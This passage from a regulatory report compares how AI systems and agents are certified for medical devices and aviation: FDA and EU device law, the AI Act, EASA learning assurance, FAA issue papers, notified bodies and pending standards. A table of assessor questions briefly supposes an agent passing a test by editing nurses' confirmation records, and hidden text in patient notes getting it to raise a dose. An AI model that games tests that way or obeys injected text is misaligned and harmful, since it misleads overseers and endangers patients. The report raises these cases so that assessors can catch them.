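That could take a long time. Covington notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, FDA made policy through individual decisions, including those on the first change control plans. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing procedures, while those for control after sale may need new powers. If so, FDA could start expecting more benchmarks well before it can require the monitoring meant to compensate for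 uncertainty. For now, a manufacturer should ask FDA about its particular device before starting expensive tests.

### One assessment under two EU laws

In the EU, a diagnostic or treatment device must meet device law and, from August 2028, usually the AI Act's high-risk requirements too. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, two bodies of member-state representatives, published the main guidance on combining them, MDCG 2025-6, in June 2025. The guidance is not binding. It also predates the Digital Omnibus, so it gives the old start date of August 2027 for the high-risk requirements.

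The manufacturer first classifies its software under device law, which puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Because a notified body must assess such software, it is high-risk under the AI Act, but that status doesn't raise its class under device law.

Since one assessment covers both laws, the evidence for the brain-scan software would fit together like this:

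| Subject | Evidence under device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | A clinical evaluation showing that benefits outweigh risks | Accuracy measures in the instructions, and evidence of robustness |
| Data | Enough clinical data to support the evaluation | The origin and preparation of training and test data, and checks for bias |
| Human control | A design that radiologists can use safely | Ways to override the software, and measures against relying on it too readily |
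| Records | Complaints and results from monitoring after sale | Automatic logs while the software runs |
| Incidents | Reports of serious harm to patients | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights |

The incident row shows how the two laws can divide a task. If the software misses a bleed and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under device law. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, so the manufacturer doesn't have to report the death again under that Act.

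Other rows require more judgement. A test set of 1,500 scans could support both the clinical evaluation and the check for bias, but only if it includes enough patients from each relevant group. A set with only 30 elderly women might be adequate for measuring overall performance but useless for measuring performance in that group. The manufacturer should plan the test set to meet both laws before collecting the scans.

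Retraining is also harder to arrange in the EU than in the United States. The AI Act lets a notified body assess planned changes in advance, but EU device law has no equivalent of the US statute, so the brain-scan company could still need its notified body's approval for each planned update.

### The proposal to take devices out of the Act's direct reach

If legislators accept the Commission's proposal to move medical devices to Section B, the high-risk requirements will apply to manufacturers only through device law. The proposal would also add change control plans to device law, so that a manufacturer could agree on future changes with its notified body. Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the proposal.

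Manufacturers argue that devices already undergo clinical evaluation, audits and monitoring, and that a second set of rules adds cost and delay without making patients safer. The comparison above partly supports them, since device law already covers risk management, performance and monitoring after sale in detail, and requires more than the AI Act does on clinical benefit.

Consumer, health and standards organisations object that device law lacks specific rules on AI. They are right about several duties in the table, since device law doesn't expressly require the manufacturer to examine training data for bias, log the software's operation automatically or counter radiologists' over-reliance on the software. A careful notified body might ask about all of these, but another might not. If legislators used the same wording as for cars, the Commission would have no deadline for adding such duties.

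The Omnibus weakened the case for a full transfer because the Commission can now remove duplicated duties and keep those on bias and logging, though manufacturers don't yet know which duties it will remove. Legislators could separately add the plan for future changes to device law while leaving devices in Section A. The brain-scan company would then have a way to retrain its model, and the Act's requirements for the data it uses would still apply.

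## Aviation: fitting AI into design certification

Unlike medical device manufacturers, who can propose their own performance limits in a change control plan, aircraft manufacturers start from limits that aviation authorities set decades ago. These include a target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Software developers meet these targets by following a strict development process designed for code written by people. EASA has been working since 2020 on what should replace parts of that process for trained models. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is addressing the same problem one project at a time.

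### Severity, probability and development level

Engineers first ask what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft, and rank each "failure condition" by its severity. For large aeroplanes, each rank has a maximum average probability. Each rank also has a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software and electronics involved.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Level |
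|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher crew workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |

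The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Large aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of that rate.

Engineers can use service records to estimate how often a valve or sensor fails. They don't estimate a failure rate for software, because a programming error is present on every flight but causes a failure only under particular conditions. Testing software enough to demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate is also impractical, so engineers use the development level instead of a measured rate. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D.

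*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation as proof that quantitative safety thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. This is only partly true of software, since nobody measures whether level A code fails less than once in a billion hours. The safety record of airliners suggests that the development process works for handwritten code, but that record isn't evidence that a model developed in another way is safe.

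Failures of the cockpit aid that suggests diversions could fall into several severity ranks. A bad suggestion might be a minor failure if the crew can spot it easily, and a major one if checking it takes up much of their attention in an emergency. If the aid could fly the diversion by itself, a wrong choice might be catastrophic.

### Why a trained model does not fit

DO-178C requires engineers to trace requirements to code and code back to requirements. Suppose an aircraft must warn the crew when it will land with less than 30 minutes of fuel. Engineers break this into detailed requirements, and programmers write code for each one. Reviewers then check that every requirement has code and tests, and that every line of code serves a requirement. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

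A landing aid might use a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. Engineers can write a requirement for how accurately the network must locate the runway's corners. But the network has perhaps millions of weights, and a reviewer can't pick out any weight or group of weights and check that it implements the requirement.

Code coverage tests also don't work for neural networks. In ordinary software, they reveal code that no test has run. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace) point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

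A trained network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image, so *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is slightly misleading when it argues that trained networks break DO-178C's assumption of deterministic behaviour. The difficulty is that nobody can work out the answer from the requirements, or be sure that a slightly different image won't produce a very different answer. An agent built on a language model adds real randomness to this problem.

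### EASA's framework

EASA has published its expectations in a series of non-binding concept papers. The second, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has (EASA, 2026). The sub-levels below follow the summary in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), and the examples apply them to the diversion aid.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
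|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Files weather reports for later study |
| 1A | Adds to what a person perceives | Highlights storms on the map |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Ranks the available airports |
| 2A | Carries out actions towards a person's goal, under that person's oversight | Enters a route to the airport the crew chose |
| 2B | Shares a goal with a person and adapts to the situation with them | Revises the route with the crew as the weather changes |
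| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can step in when alerted | Diverts the aircraft while someone on the ground is on call |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involvement | Diverts an aircraft that nobody supervises |

An AI system's level of authority is separate from the severity of its possible failures. An aid that only ranks airports is at Level 1B, but it may still need development assurance level C if a bad ranking could cause a major failure condition.

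The main replacement for line-by-line traceability is "learning assurance". EASA defines this as planned work that gives enough confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well on new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how EASA extends the usual V-shaped process, in which requirements go down one side and tests come up the other, into a W with a second V for data and training. For the landing aid, the work would go roughly like this:

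1. Define the operational design domain, such as the types of runway, distances, weather and light in which the aid must work.
2. Collect and label images from that domain, and keep the training, validation and test images separate.
3. Train the network on the ground, and record the data and settings behind each version.
4. Estimate how well the network will perform on new images.
5. Transfer the network to the aircraft's computer and show that this hasn't made it worse.
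6. Test the complete system, including with images from outside the domain.

The fourth step needs what EASA calls a quantifiable generalisation bound. One simple bound, Hoeffding's inequality, uses n independent test images that the network has never seen. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by no more than:

√(ln 20 / 2n)

The maker needs about 15,000 images for a margin of one percentage point and about 1.5 million for a margin of a tenth of a point. The bound covers only the conditions in the test images, which is why the operational design domain matters so much. The bound also applies only to single images, so the maker still has to show how often errors in successive images would combine to cause a dangerous landing.

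EASA also requires explanations for two audiences. Engineers and investigators need to understand how the network produces its results, while pilots need less detail but need it quickly. For example, the landing aid could draw its estimate of the runway over the camera picture, so the crew would see at once if it had marked a taxiway instead.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their decision-making. Taken literally, that would exclude most neural networks. EASA is more flexible, and expects additional safety measures where engineers can't fully explain a model. It also requires the maker to plan for pilots who trust the system too much or too little, because having a human "in the loop" is not enough alone.

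According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept AI only in parts that need neither level A nor level B, and only if engineers trained it offline on labelled examples. It also will not lower a model's level merely because the model is one part of a larger system. An independent safeguard like the one on the infusion pump could therefore make an aircraft safer without making the network eligible for use in the flight controls.

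### Following the data requirement from the AI Act

Under Article 108, the AI Act's high-risk requirements have to be applied to aircraft through aviation rules. EASA, which drafts those rules, has divided the work into stages. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, call for a general framework first and then adaptations of 17 sets of aviation rules, from aircraft design to ground handling.

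EASA published the framework for public comment in November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, the draft proposes "detailed specifications" on trustworthy AI. Article 10, on data, is an example of how a general requirement changes when it is adapted for aviation.

| Stage | What it requires | What it means for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, complete and free of errors as far as possible | No direct duty, because aircraft are in Section B |
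| AI Act, Article 108 | The Commission must take Article 10 into account | No duty for the maker |
| NPA 2025-07 | A defined operating domain, with training, validation and test data that represent it | The maker shows that its images cover the runways, weather and light in the domain |
| Concept paper objectives | Evidence that the data leave no safety gaps in the domain | The maker counts images for each combination of conditions |
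| Second notice, still to come | Links to existing aviation regulations | The evidence becomes part of design approval |

EASA told Halldale that the proposal also covers traceable data, independent datasets, quality controls and labelling. This makes compliance easier to check than under the Act, which never defines "sufficiently representative". An assessor can compare the landing aid's images with a written list of conditions and ask for more pictures of wet runways at dusk, for example.

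The requirement on coverage gaps is strict. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain into small cells, or hypercubes, and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Six conditions, such as distance and sun angle, with ten steps each produce a million cells, so at 30 images per cell the maker needs 30 million images. Four more conditions would raise the number of cells to 10 billion. The maker can leave out impossible combinations and use simulated images, but must justify both.

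Article 10 also requires providers to check for bias. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, links this duty to an objective on unfair bias in EASA's ethics assessment. That objective matters little for a camera used to view runways, but the FAA gives an example where bias is a safety problem: a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others.

The maker of an agent built on a foundation model would struggle to meet these requirements, because it has never seen the model's training data. An agent that reads free text also has no short list of conditions to divide into cells.

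### Learning in service and systems without a pilot

For now, EASA does not allow certified systems to learn during operation. Engineers must train new versions on the ground and release them through a controlled change process, while the organisation monitors the system in service for deviations.

This is clear for a model's weights but less so for an agent's memory. If the diversion aid keeps notes from earlier flights, its maker would struggle to argue that this isn't learning. The safest course would be to erase the notes after each flight.

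EASA (2026) published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also adds Level 3, where a person may supervise remotely or not take part at all.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the paper proposes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring in place of a human. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Delegated oversight requires a very broad reading of that article, which calls for oversight by "natural persons". Aviation rules have more leeway because they only have to take the article into account.

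In remote oversight, the supervisor depends on the system to detect when it needs help, so if the system makes a mistake with high confidence, it may never send an alert. An independent monitor that raises alerts by itself would reduce this risk.

Issue 03 would also let manufacturers use large language models bought from a supplier, but it would limit how critical the models' functions could be and require careful evaluation of their performance. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) argues that such machines need both certification and rules that define what authority they have and who is responsible when automated decisions cause harm.

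### A late standard and an unfinished consultation

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, and models that learn from data with or without labels. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months, but it did not close until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments. It is therefore unclear which parts of the proposal will change.

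Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the second notice was due in 2026, but it too was still unpublished in September. It matters more to manufacturers than the first because it will connect the general framework to the rules that authorities use to approve designs. Until it is published, EASA can handle individual applications through special conditions, which are extra requirements for novel features of one design. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that EASA had already begun to do this, and expected the first approvals by the end of that year.

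Manufacturers are also waiting for a technical standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce one for machine learning. The standard will appear as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first American ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). At that point, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) confirms that the standard was still a draft in October.

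The standard treats the trained model and its data processing as one "machine learning constituent" with a defined boundary. Engineers follow the new learning process inside that boundary and the existing systems, software and hardware standards outside it. This should let a manufacturer add a model to an aircraft without rewriting the rest of the aircraft's certification evidence.

The first edition will cover only models that engineers train offline on labelled examples, up to level C, and will leave out human factors and information security. It would exclude most language-model agents, since their suppliers usually train them partly by reinforcement learning. The committee plans to cover more techniques in a second edition. Its preliminary report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, as are the supporting information and worked examples for the first edition.

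### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started later and does not plan to develop a general framework before approving applications. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets seven principles, the first of which is to use existing aviation requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. When a project raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution in an "issue paper".

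| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General framework first, then applications | Applications first, then standards |
| Tool for early projects | Special conditions based on the concept papers | Issue papers |
| Initial limit | Nothing at level A or B | Low-criticality uses, such as level D advice |
| Learning in service | Not permitted | Initial approvals only for models that stay fixed |
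| AI as a partner | "Human-AI teaming" at Level 2 | A tool, never a member of the crew |

The FAA and EASA disagree on the last row, which concerns how to describe AI. The FAA warns against describing it in human terms, because pilots might expect it to fail as a person would. A language model may give a wrong answer fluently, without the hesitation a human colleague might show when unsure of a calculation. EASA's levels make the division of authority clearer, but the word "teaming" could encourage pilots to expect human-like failures. A manufacturer seeking approval from both should probably design and describe its aid as a tool, even if EASA places it at Level 2.

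American industry mostly supports the FAA's approach. AIA, the aerospace manufacturers' association, wants regulators to start with lower-risk uses and add rules only to fill real gaps. A speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* contrasted building from concrete examples with trying to regulate every possibility in advance.

An issue paper settles the question for only one project, so the next applicant may have to negotiate again. The process can also be slow. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill before Congress that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the process, although the bill mainly concerns air taxis and similar aircraft.

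The FAA was part of the group that helped EASA develop its proposal. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies also agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

### Early projects and research trials

In the best-documented certification project, a small one, Collins Aerospace wanted to use a compact neural network to suggest efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins deliberately chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes every decision. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, details of the data and training, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, applicable to several of its equipment standards, that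 sets out how this evidence can show compliance.

Collins could use the original algorithm to generate the right answer for as many test cases as its engineers wanted. Few agents would have such a reference. An agent choosing a diversion airport would not, because experienced pilots may disagree about the best one. The project shows that existing US rules can accommodate a neural network, but it provides little evidence about harder functions.

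Landing aids are more demanding, and work on them is still at the research stage. The FAA and the Swiss company Daedalean flight-tested a system that uses neural networks to guide an aircraft to a runway. Aviation Week expected the results to help shape certification requirements (*FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*).

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) examines what a network has learned after being trained to locate key points of a runway in images. The network represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers, which the researchers broke down into a small set of recurring components. They separated the components that carry content from those that reflect style, and checked that the predictions relied largely on content. The same analysis could run in flight to detect unfamiliar images.

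Evidence about which features a network uses addresses a weakness of ordinary tests. A network might do well on 15,000 test images because it has learned to recognise something that usually appears near runways, and then fail at an airport without it. But evidence that the network uses the right features doesn't give a failure rate, so the maker would also need test results.

EASA's MLEAP project looked for practical ways to show that a model generalises and is robust to small changes in its input, and that its data are complete and representative. EASA calls these topics central to making AI assurance feasible. The agency needed a research project to find methods for meeting its own objectives, which suggests that early applicants face a hard task.

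Agents are at an earlier stage. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) evaluates language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. At EASA's conference in September, Kairós Aeroespacial presented a cockpit system that organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty, much like the diversion aid. The system was one of ten finalists among 50 competition entries. Kairós says the pilot still makes the decisions, which would keep the system at Level 1.

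### Whether the caution is justified

The strict limits on AI keep agents out of the functions where a failure would do the most harm, but critics can argue that they also keep out the agents' benefits. A landing aid that stopped crews from lining up with a taxiway might prevent accidents, but certification has traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails, not the accidents the equipment prevents.

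The development levels provide an argument for the current limit, though EASA justifies it by the lack of experience and accepted methods. If 500 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year with an aid running in the background, where the crew couldn't see its output, they would fly 1.5 million hours a year in total. By the rule of three, supporting the level C target of one failure in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about ten weeks. The level B target would take 20 years and the level A target 2,000 years.

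Measurements from flights can support certifying a trained model up to level C, provided that the flights represent the intended use and somebody recognises every failure. Above level C, authorities have to trust the development process, as they do for handwritten code. Learning assurance doesn't yet have the service record to justify that trust, so the scheme seems to be working as intended when it keeps agents out of critical functions.

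Issue 03 proposes letting an EASA board lower an AI system's required level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. A landing aid that would otherwise need level B might then qualify at level C, the highest that EASA initially accepts for AI. The idea is sound, but a maker would have to support the claimed benefit with evidence at least as good as the evidence about failures. Otherwise, the reduction would become an easy way to avoid the limit.

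The delays are harder to defend for advisory systems. A training manager quoted by Halldale said that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035 and no Level 3B systems before 2050. Level 1 advisory systems can come sooner, but manufacturers still have neither a finished standard nor final rules for them. If approval is slow, pilots may turn to tablet applications outside the certified aircraft, where the authority examines much less of the software, and could end up relying on worse advice.

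Users may want to adopt AI more slowly than manufacturers do. About two-thirds of aviation professionals in an EASA survey rejected at least one of the proposed uses of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. Their concerns included the limits of AI's performance and who would be liable for its mistakes.

Aviation companies will probably use AI agents first in offices and workshops. EASA says an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. For example, an agent could draft a list of certification requirements, and an engineer could check each one against the regulation. If the engineer stopped checking because the list was usually right, the agent would need qualification at a level that matched the risk.

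## Finding competent assessors and usable standards

EASA assesses aircraft designs itself, but the maker of a medical device usually has to hire a notified body. From August 2028, that body must also check a new high-risk agent against the AI Act. Notified bodies have barely begun to qualify for this work, and most of the standards that would guide them are still drafts.

### What the assessor must be able to do

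A factory auditor checks that the production line keeps making the approved product, for instance by reading calibration records and measuring finished units. An auditor of conventional software picks a requirement and follows it through the code to a test. An agent's behaviour comes largely from a trained model, so its assessor also has to judge experiments. For the infusion pump's agent, that takes several kinds of expertise:

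| Question about the pump's agent | Expertise needed |
|---|---|
| Do the maker's 3,000 clean runs count as 3,000 independent ones? | Statistics |
| Did the agent pass a test by editing the record of nurses' confirmations? | Reading agents' logs |
| Can hidden text in a patient's notes make it raise the dose? | Security testing |
| Could a rate within the prescribed range still harm this patient? | Clinical pharmacology |
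| Would the maker find out if its supplier replaced the model? | Building products on foundation models |

Hardly anyone has all five, so the notified body needs a team. Article 31 of the AI Act lets it use outside specialists, but its own staff must be able to evaluate their work. A body that hires a security firm to attack the pump's agent therefore needs an employee who can tell a thorough attack from a superficial one.

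Little written guidance exists on these skills. A 2024 European technical report on AI conformity assessment covers the difficulties AI creates in assessing software engineering, data quality and engineering processes, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, but it predates most guidance on agents. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists major published standards, including a 2026 one on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but none for people who test agents. The UK and Germany told the UN that the technical services that assess vehicles had no frame of reference for auditing AI.

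The Omnibus will at least make a notified body's claimed expertise visible, because each designation will carry codes for the product laws and AI technologies it covers. The pump's maker needs a body with code AIP 0111, for medical devices, and the right technology code. Two technology codes seem to fit. AIH 0301 covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", in the words of the European Parliament and Council of the EU. The safest choice is a body that holds both. Even so, a body might have earned AIH 0401 by assessing something quite different, because the code groups agents with every other emerging technology.

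### How many bodies are available

A national authority must verify a body's competence and notify the Commission and the other member states before the body can assess products under the Act, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, will do this for radio equipment. The notification rules have applied since August 2025, but some countries appointed their authorities late, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

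Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, warned in May 2026 that these bodies could be designated under the AI Act only after the EU and national governments had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. Probably none or almost none have therefore been designated.

DIGITALEUROPE cites a Team-NB estimate that only about 20 of the 44 medical device bodies intend to seek designation. If all 44 now assess equal numbers of AI devices, each of the 20 would end up with more than twice as many. Clients of the other 24 would have to switch to a new body or hire a second one. Some of the 20 that intend to apply may also lack the necessary staff.

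Both associations fear a repeat of the delays that followed the EU's current medical device regulations. A body that applied in January 2027 and waited a year for designation would have seven months to assess all its clients' new AI devices before August 2028. The exemption for models already on sale will reduce the initial rush, but it would not help a company launching its first diagnostic agent.

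### The single application and the 18-month rule

The Omnibus offers two ways to speed this up. The first lets a body submit one application and undergo one assessment for both the AI Act and the sector law. Bodies that already hold a sector designation can also apply this way and reuse their existing documents and certificates. A body designated under several Section A laws needs to apply only once for all of them.

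This procedure is available only where the sector law provides for it. If medical device law did not, a body that assesses medical devices would have to go through the AI Act's separate procedure, although it could still submit its old paperwork as evidence.

The second measure lets existing sector bodies assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the Act, if an authority has already checked, as part of their sector notification, that they meet the Act's main requirements on independence and competence. In April, DIGITALEUROPE wrote that most sector bodies had not completed that step. The measure therefore helps bodies that can already prove their competence, but it does not create new assessors.

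It is also unclear how long this power lasts. A recital describes it as lasting 18 months from the Omnibus's entry into force, until late January 2028. The article in the official EU text gives no end date for the power, but requires these bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The high-risk duties for products start six months later, on 2 August 2028.

Under the recital, a body still waiting for designation would lose its power to assess just as demand peaked, but the literal wording of the article would presumably let it continue if it had applied on time. The literal reading seems stronger because recitals cannot override the articles of an EU law, but relying on it would still be risky. A manufacturer should ask its notified body now whether the body qualifies for the transitional power and when it will apply for designation.

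### Where the harmonised standards stand

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a revised deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. Only one standard was finished by the time of that update.

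Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the position of the others in July:

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Finished; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Consultation until 20 August |
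| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Consultation until 16 July |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation over; another vote to follow |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; data quality and governance | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, EN 18286 exists alongside ISO/IEC 42001 because the EU's AI Office concluded in 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its citation to 14 October.

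The citation of EN 18286 has a limited effect because a standard gives a presumption of compliance only with the requirements it covers, as the European Commission noted in its request. EN 18286 was written for Article 17, on quality management. Until standards or common specifications cover the Act's other requirements, makers cannot assess their own products and would have to turn to notified bodies, which are also in short supply. Team-NB adds that assessments become more complex without standards.

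None of the drafts in the table is specifically about agents. The drafts on risk management and logging could still apply to the pump, but an assessor would have to decide what they mean for an agent's memory or its choice of tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A standard specifying which model versions, tool calls and memory contents to record would help makers trace drift and give assessors something definite to check.

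### Why the standards are late

According to a presentation to the Council of the European Union, the delay arose because the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time to reach, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had already reported in 2024 that committees struggled even to agree on which new projects to start. Commission officials attend meetings and point out problems but do not take part in the drafting, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

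CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to save time. If a draft gets a positive result in the public enquiry, the organisations can skip the formal vote and leave outstanding comments for the next edition. This is a reasonable way to get a first set of standards, but it could cause problems when the standards are applied to agents. A hospital that pointed out a gap in the logging draft this summer might have to wait until the second edition for a fix.

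There is also less opportunity to object to a standard before it is published. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed. Early scrutiny matters because a weak standard, once cited, gives every maker that follows it a presumption of compliance.

### Standards that join the AI Act to sector law

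Even if the set of AI Act standards were complete, the pump's maker would still be following one standard for AI risks and another for medical device risks. The Omnibus therefore requires the Commission to request standards, or similar documents, that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and a sector law.

For the pump, a joint standard could define one hazard analysis covering overdoses caused by either a broken motor or a bad proposal from the agent, along with one set of tests and one log format. An assessor would then work through a single list of requirements instead of deciding how two lists overlap.

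The request covers all of Annex I, including the vehicle and aviation laws in Section B. Those sectors rely mainly on detailed regulations and authorities' own procedures, so joint standards would probably help medical device makers first.

These standards are unlikely to arrive soon. The law requires the Commission to make the request "without undue delay" but sets no deadline for the standards. According to the recitals, they should build on harmonised standards already cited under each law. For AI, only EN 18286 is currently cited, so work could start with quality management but would have to wait for the drafts on risk and data. A manufacturer launching in 2028 should prepare its own table matching each piece of evidence to both laws, and ask its notified body to agree to it before testing starts.

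### Signs of a weak assessment

An assessor short of time or expertise may accept the maker's test report without checking it. An assessor that relies on what a company shows it can miss fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The company hid the evidence before announced inspections. EU device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

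Under the AI Act, a notified body dissatisfied with the maker's tests must run its own. It can also demand access to the training and test data and, as a last resort, to the model. A small independent test would expose a badly wrong report. If the pump's maker claims fewer than one unsafe proposal in 1,000 but the true rate is one in 100, 300 runs have a 95% chance of showing at least one unsafe proposal. If the true rate is one in 500, the chance falls to 45%. The assessor therefore still needs the maker's larger set of runs and should inspect the raw logs.

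Certificates can also be too narrow. A company could advertise a certificate for a version of the agent without web search or memory, and let hospitals assume it covers the product they are buying. Nannini and colleagues recommend that makers begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The notified body could attach that inventory to the certificate and mark which items it tested. A hospital could then see whether anyone had tested the connection to its patient records.

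Two bodies may reach different verdicts on the same agent even if both are competent. Suppose each requires 3,000 clean runs. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 runs has only a 22% chance of passing, so the two bodies would disagree about 35% of the time. A maker that could try five such bodies in turn would have a 72% chance of passing at least once.

Notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse, which makes it harder for applicants to shop around. They should also pool their test results, so that a second body's 3,000 runs add to the first's instead of replacing them. Where bodies disagree because of poor skills, an authority could send every body the same agent with known faults and compare what each one finds. A list of guidelines published on IPEX, a document exchange for EU parliaments, includes guidance on assessors' competences and designation. That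 guidance could set out such an exercise.

The last problem is that manufacturers pay the bodies that assess them. Article 31 bars a notified body from having a stake in the product or advising the maker, but the body may still be tempted to approve a product to keep the client. The current shortage weakens this temptation because a body with a long queue loses little by refusing a certificate, but the queue also gives it more reason to hurry.

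The Omnibus has a better arrangement for some other AI systems, mainly those where one company supplies both the model and the system. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly, but the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly. The arrangement excludes products covered by Annex I, so the pump's maker will still choose its own assessor. Extending it to medical devices would remove much of the assessor's incentive to please the client, but the Commission would need enough qualified bodies to choose from.

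## Deciding whether a change needs a new approval

A notified body's certificate for the infusion pump's agent can last up to five years. In that time, the foundation model's developer will probably replace the model several times, the pump's maker will want to add tools, and the agent's memory will fill with notes. Having a notified body review every change would take up the time of assessors, who are already scarce, but if no changes were reviewed, the hospital would be using an agent that differs from the one certified.

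### The AI Act's test

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the modified system as a "new" system that needs a "new" assessment.

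The maker may be able to reuse some of its evidence. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law. The guide does not require makers to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. If the pump's foundation model changed, the proof that separate software blocks every excessive dose would still hold, but most test results for the agent itself would not.

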